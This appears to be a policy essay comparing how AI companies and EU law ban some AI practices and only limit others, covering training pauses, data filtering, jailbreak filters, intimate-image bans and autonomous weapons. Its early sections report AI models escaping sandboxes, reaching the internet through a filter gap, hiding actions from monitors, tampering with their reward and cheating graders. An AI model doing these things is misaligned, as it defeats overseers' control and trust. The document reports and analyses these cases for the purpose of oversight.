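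Anthropic's August training pause followed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems. The company also paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models and later resumed them. Before most of the training restarted, Anthropic installed a classifier in the risky environments to catch a model trying to escape. It modified the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading detection, a problem that also arises when training grades a model's chain of thought.

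*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters whenever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and restarted those that met stricter rules, beginning with safety and alignment research. On 18 August, a significant amount of work involving its new model, Astra, was still paused.

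The September suspension began when an OpenAI agent on a search task reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The agent was meant to use a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the filter on internet addresses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run and later suspended its other work with tools on its most capable models. The public learned of this days later, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the decision to separate incidents that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. The company put the pause at 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but most of the work probably stopped for less time because OpenAI stopped the single run first.

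OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but was speaking for himself, said in November that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. That would be a good reason not to rely on the penalty, though it may not have been OpenAI's reason.

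In every case the company decided what to stop and when to restart, without needing a regulator's approval. Under OpenAI's August procedures, its safety, security and research teams must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a good model because she sees pacing as taking "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, not as a fixed delay. The article also warned that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* observes that neither company came close to the kind of pause campaigners want, and that each stopped only the parts of its work it could not trust.

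Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

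### Would a percentage cut have worked instead?

During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and graders that a model could trick. If it had 1,000 environments and 100 were flawed, cutting 100 at random would have removed about ten of the flawed ones and kept 90. The result could be worse if a team chose the cuts, because it would keep the environments where scores rose fastest, and scores rise quickly once a model has found a trick.

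Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real but flawed environments, which models had cheated in or reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it), attacked outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic sells, did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that flawed environments are dangerous in concentration, but not how many a company could safely mix with sound ones, which anyone setting a percentage limit would need to know. Training copies of one model on mixes with 1%, 5% and 10% flawed environments would help to answer that.

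A limit on quantity would have helped with a different part of the problem, the backlog of unchecked environments. If a company builds 200 environments a week and its reviewers can check 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week. Limiting new environments to 150 a week would stop the growth without anyone having to identify the bad ones. The April freeze was in effect a temporary limit of zero. The checks would still have to be good, and Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

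Monitoring, like a tax, gives a company some reason to run fewer agents with tools but doesn't require it to. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so 100 GPU-hours of agent activity take roughly 120 in total.

A percentage cap is least useful for internet access. OpenAI now trains its leading models without internet access, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will restore it only when better safeguards "justify broader internet access". If the rule had let 5% of training runs go online, each of those runs could have caused an incident like the one in September. OpenAI had already blocked internet access for the run involved in that incident, but failed to enforce the block. When the company later had agents attack its defences, they found new ways to reach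 the live internet, which it then closed.

The rule is also about training rather than evaluation, and OpenAI says only that "most" evaluation can be done without the internet. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation. Anthropic asks the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep cyber tests offline by default. It allows exceptions where it and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned task.

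### Removing dangerous material or containing it afterwards

AI models learn from text before they learn from graders, and some of that text explains how to make dangerous things. A company can remove this text before training, or it can keep the text, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that block dangerous answers.

OpenAI says in *GPT-5.4 Thinking* that it filters its training data to reduce personal information, and that classifiers help "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving a minor. No such content should be used at all, but a classifier that sorts billions of documents will miss some, so a company can bar it and still only reduce it.

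Anthropic's summer incidents show the weakness of relying on safeguards added after training. The Claude models on general sale have classifiers that block hacking requests, but the models that broke into real systems were running without those safeguards so that testers could measure the models' abilities. The ability to hack is still in the model, so anyone who gets a copy without the safeguards gets it too.

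In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues compared filtering a model's training data with existing methods of protecting models. They removed text related to biological threats and then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. To simulate an attack, they trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the existing methods, which have rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search engine might, the filtered models could use it. The models were also small by commercial standards.

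Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that filtering training data worked better as models grew. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their largest models, the effect on medicine was like training with 7,000 times less compute. Anthropic reported a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), where filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction cut a model's score above random guessing by about a third. How much filtering reduces dangerous knowledge therefore varies widely with the method and the subject.

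A percentage target suits this case better than the others because a filter can't remove every dangerous document. Suppose a company has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of those but also removes 1% of the harmless ones. The classifier deletes 95,000 dangerous documents and about 10 million harmless ones, and 5,000 dangerous ones remain. A stricter setting would catch more of them but also delete more of the ordinary biology that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

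A target for removing dangerous training data should be based on tests of how much dangerous knowledge the finished model has, and how much extra training an attacker needs to restore what was removed, rather than on a count of documents. If the target counts documents, a company could meet a 95% target by deleting 95,000 introductory pages and keeping the 5,000 most detailed instructions, much as a farmer can cut the tonnage of pesticides and keep using the most poisonous.

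Hacking is harder to filter than biology because a model that can find and repair a flaw in software can usually also exploit it. Removing the ability to exploit flaws would probably damage the ability to repair them, which customers pay for. That may be why both companies have dealt with hacking through isolation, monitoring and restricted access.

### Why the companies ban some things and only limit others

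The practices that the companies try to rule out have easy alternatives. A grader can score a final answer without reading the reasoning behind it, and an agent can learn to search on a stored copy of the web. The companies also say that breaking these rules would weaken their defences. For example, grading the chain of thought could leave the monitors that read it unable to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI bases its internet rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

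The companies have permanently banned only practices they say they can do without, and have limited those that make their models better. Reinforcement learning and agents with tools are among the main sources of progress, and much useful science is close to dangerous science. In these areas, the companies have stopped work for days or weeks, fixed what they could and restarted. OpenAI says that its security work has caused great cost and delay, and that it expects to "hit pause" again.

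The percentages in these cases are mostly measurements taken afterwards, such as the 1.5% of attempts in which a grader saw the model's thoughts or the 10% of environments with faults. Neither company has said what figure would make it stop. Anthropic froze its environments because staff judged that the checking had fallen behind, and OpenAI has named no test that a safeguard must pass before its models go back online. Outsiders therefore can't predict when either company will lift a ban or judge whether it lifted one too early.

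## AI uses that the law bans and AI risks that it only reduces

Lawmakers divide AI uses much as the companies do. They ban some and require developers to make others safer, but they have to publish the dividing line and attach penalties to it. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which bans a short list of practices and sets safety requirements for "high-risk" systems and the most capable general models. It also requires that people be told when they are dealing with some other AI systems, and it leaves most of the rest alone.

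### What Article 5 prohibits

The first eight bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, and the EU added two more on 2 December 2026.

| Banned practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Using subliminal or deceptive techniques to push people into harmful decisions | Persuasion that is unlikely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | The same |
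| Scoring people on their behaviour, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion | Scores for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping people assess facts linked to a crime |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build a recognition database | Targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
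| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully collected data |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Certain searches for victims, suspects and serious threats |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Images made with consent, and some medical uses |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Criminal investigations and safety testing |

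Hogan Lovells' *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the original eight bans on one page, but their conditions matter. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, manipulation is illegal only if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, changes what they decide, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Most of these bans depend on where or why the software is used, rather than on how capable it is. For example, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but may not use the same software on its staff. None of the bans exempts small-scale use, so an employer breaks the law whether it monitors the emotions of one worker or 1,000.

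### The duty to reduce risk

High-risk systems include AI that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps to run medical devices. Companies may sell these systems, but Article 9 requires a risk management process for as long as they are in use. A company must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design "as far as technically feasible", and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's phrase does not mention cost, whereas British safety law lets an employer refuse a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

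The same article, as reproduced on the website of the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires something close to a percentage target. Companies must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants under 50 and 8% of older ones. One company might allow a gap of at most one percentage point and retrain the tool until it passes, while another might allow three points. The law requires the threshold to suit the system's purpose but doesn't specify the number, leaving much of the detail to technical standards.

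Those standards are late, and the EU has postponed the duties. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the duties will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI inside products such as toys and lifts. By December 2027, the original bans will have applied for almost three years. Legislators could start them early because a company does not need a test method to stop scraping faces. But guidance on the bans was late too. The Commission published its guidelines on the first eight two days after they took effect, and its guidelines on the newest two were still drafts when those began.

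Developers of general-purpose models above the Act's compute threshold have separate duties. They must test their models, including by attacking them, and assess and mitigate the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not state how much risk may remain.

An employer who uses AI to guess whether a cleaner is bored breaks a ban, while a company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon only has to reduce that risk. The weapon would do more harm, but making it is already a crime, and banning the model would also stop its many legitimate uses. Emotion-reading software at work has few legitimate uses that the ban's exceptions don't already protect.

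### How live facial recognition changed lists

*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic study of the bans, recounts that the Commission's first draft, in 2021, already banned some police use of live facial recognition. The draft made exceptions for certain searches and treated recognition on recorded footage as high-risk instead of banning it.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions to the ban on live recognition. It also voted to ban recognition in recorded footage unless a judge had approved a search connected with a serious crime. National governments wanted to keep the live exceptions for their police, and the final compromise restored them. It also returned recognition in recorded footage to the high-risk list, with a separate approval requirement. Police may therefore be breaking the law if they use software to recognise a woman as she crosses a square,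 while running the same software on the recording the next day is classed as high-risk.

The exceptions for live scanning let police search for missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, and suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They also let police respond to threats to life or threats of terrorism. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. The ban therefore works like a licence. It restricts why the police may scan a crowd, and each approval must limit the time and place, but the Act sets no maximum number of faces, so a search for one missing child at a busy station might scan 50,000 people.

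### The ban on AI-generated intimate images

In 2026 the EU amended the Act, mostly to simplify it and delay its deadlines. Meanwhile, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused international outrage by producing sexualised pictures of real people. Both the Parliament and the member governments then asked for a new ban, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped write the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to stop reprimanding platforms and instead "tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

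In comments published in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Finland's government warned that new prohibitions could delay the amendments and make the law less predictable. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the bans rushed and points out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned uses. EDRi also complains that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU.

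The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans anyone from supplying a system intended to make this material, but it requires suppliers of ordinary image generators only to reduce the risk. They break the ban only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. According to the preamble, safeguards are enough if they match the state of the art and either prevent the abuse or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

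Users break the ban only if they intend to make the material. The law also allows developers to research and build the underlying ability to generate or alter images, because it restricts only what they supply.

The definition leaves out one of the best-known cases. The Grok images included a fake of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. The final text excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so this ban probably wouldn't cover a tool that made only bikini pictures, though other laws might.

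### Fines and the first days of enforcement

| Rule | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties on high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
| Marking AI-generated content in a form that machines can read | €15 million or 3% |

Large companies face a maximum fine of either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for breaking one of the duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). If a "nudification" app, which digitally undresses people in photographs, had a turnover of €2 million, it would risk at most €140,000. The fines therefore threaten general platforms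 much more than specialised apps.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

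Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a count by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported by UA.News. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed any, and 11 other countries had only temporary ones. One day is too short to judge a ban, but a website can operate from a country where the ban does not apply, whereas Sri Lanka could stop a pesticide at the port. App stores and payment companies are easier for regulators to reach, which is why the human rights group Witness wants oversight to cover them too.

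Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the law to make such images harder to produce and to force large companies to think more about safeguards. This modest forecast is consistent with how the fines are designed.

### What a block rate leaves through

Most of the safeguards that the law requires for ordinary image generators are filters, and developers also rely on filters to prevent far worse misuse. Developers often report the percentage of attacks that these filters block, so this block rate works as a percentage target for misuse.

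In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a system of classifiers against 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They used about 24% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a successor that used less computing and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers found one serious weakness in the successor in about 198,000 attempts.

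Whether such rates are good enough depends on the number of attempts and the harm that each success can do. Suppose people make a million attempts to get help with a weapon, and each one that gets through has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a mass attack. (That chance is invented, since nobody knows the real one.)

| Share of attempts blocked | Attempts that get through | Chance of at least one mass attack |
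|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | 44,000 | 36% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 0.001% |

If a filter blocked 99% of spam, few people would worry about the rest. Here, a 99% filter leaves a one in ten chance of a disaster. Intimate images are somewhere in between. If people tried to make a million of them, a 99% filter would let through 10,000, each of which could harm a real person. The EU requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images but gives no percentage, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether 99% is reliable.

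Attackers also try repeatedly. Someone with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%, but an attacker who opens ten accounts gets back to 63%. Closing accounts and detecting new ones made by the same person can therefore matter as much as the filter.

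A filter's block rate depends on which attacks the testers choose. Suppose a filter stops all of 900 crude attacks and 60 of 100 skilled ones, which gives a block rate of 96%. If the company adds 1,000 more crude attacks to the test, the rate rises to 98%, although the filter still misses 40% of the skilled attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has also measured how long its experts need to find a way past the safeguards, which is harder to inflate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a general method for getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other. Seven hours of work might stop a curious teenager but probably not a determined group. The institute had found a general method for getting past the safeguards of every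 system it had tested.

As with training data, stricter filtering of requests also blocks more harmless ones. For example, a service might handle 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the others would block 990 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it refused would be harmless.

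### Withholding a capability

A company can instead refuse a whole kind of request. OpenAI withholds the most advanced cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model from the public version, which refuses such requests whether they come from a thief or from an engineer testing her employer's network. Filtering by what someone asks for is easier than judging their intent, and it makes cover stories less useful. But defenders also lose the tool, as legitimate users usually do under a ban.

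Withholding a function leaves the ability in the model, so the protection is lost if someone gets past it or steals the model, as with Anthropic's classifiers. A company can also offer the function only to approved customers, as pharmacists sell some drugs only on prescription. If 1,000 approved users each made ten dangerous attempts, a filter that blocks 99% would let through 100, compared with 10,000 in the public example, and the company would know who had made them. The approval process is the weak point, because one dishonest employee at an approved firm could pass on the answers.

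### Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

The AI Act does not cover systems that countries use only for military purposes. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a human operator chooses their targets.

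Humanitarian groups want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks governments to ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position but bases one of its bans on a lack of meaningful human control. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles could still be allowed, with restrictions. The Red Cross has suggested limiting the types of target such weapons can attack and the duration, area and scale of their use, so some of its restrictions would limit quantities.

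The proposed ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply than the one on unpredictable weapons. Inspectors could often tell from a weapon's design and orders whether it targets people, though a weapon that attacks vehicles also kills the people inside. Predictability is a matter of degree, so a government could always claim that its own weapon was predictable enough. Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. Opponents of a new treaty often argue that these rules are enough, but the Red Cross answers that an army can't reliably obey them with a weapon whose effects it can't foresee.

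The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Countries instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

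About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so any country can block them. Shortly before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, had backed a call for negotiations. Supporters could write a separate treaty, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the main military powers would probably stay out.

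The convention has used both methods before. Its protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons, and in 1995 its members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban allows targeting lasers, even if they sometimes blind soldiers by accident. The EU's image ban similarly distinguishes tools intended for abuse from tools that can be misused.

### What the banned uses have in common

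Most of the AI uses that the EU bans wrong a particular person who has not agreed to them. An intimate image, for example, is legal if the person shown consents. Lawmakers could also describe these uses by their purpose or setting, without measuring what the software can do.

The bans also prevent few uses that people value, partly because the exceptions protect the useful cases. Organised users have often won those exceptions, while the makers of nudification apps had no comparable defenders. Police forces kept some live facial recognition, and employers kept emotion detection for safety. Armed forces are outside the Act, and several of the most powerful militaries are resisting a weapons treaty.

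Legislators could see the victims, which probably helped the ban pass. Entrevue reports that Agora Digitale Transformation found pornographic deepfakes of 50 members of the European Parliament. But a ban doesn't require visible victims, since governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

The size of the possible harm explains much less about why the law bans some AI uses and only reduces the risks of others. The EU requires developers to reduce the risks of models that might contribute to a catastrophe, but it doesn't ban those models because they also have many ordinary uses. The American bills against superintelligence would break with this pattern by banning a system for the harm it might do to everyone, before it had harmed anyone. The ban on blinding lasers is a partial precedent, but armies had other weapons and lost little by giving up the lasers, whereas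 several companies are spending enormous sums to build more capable AI.
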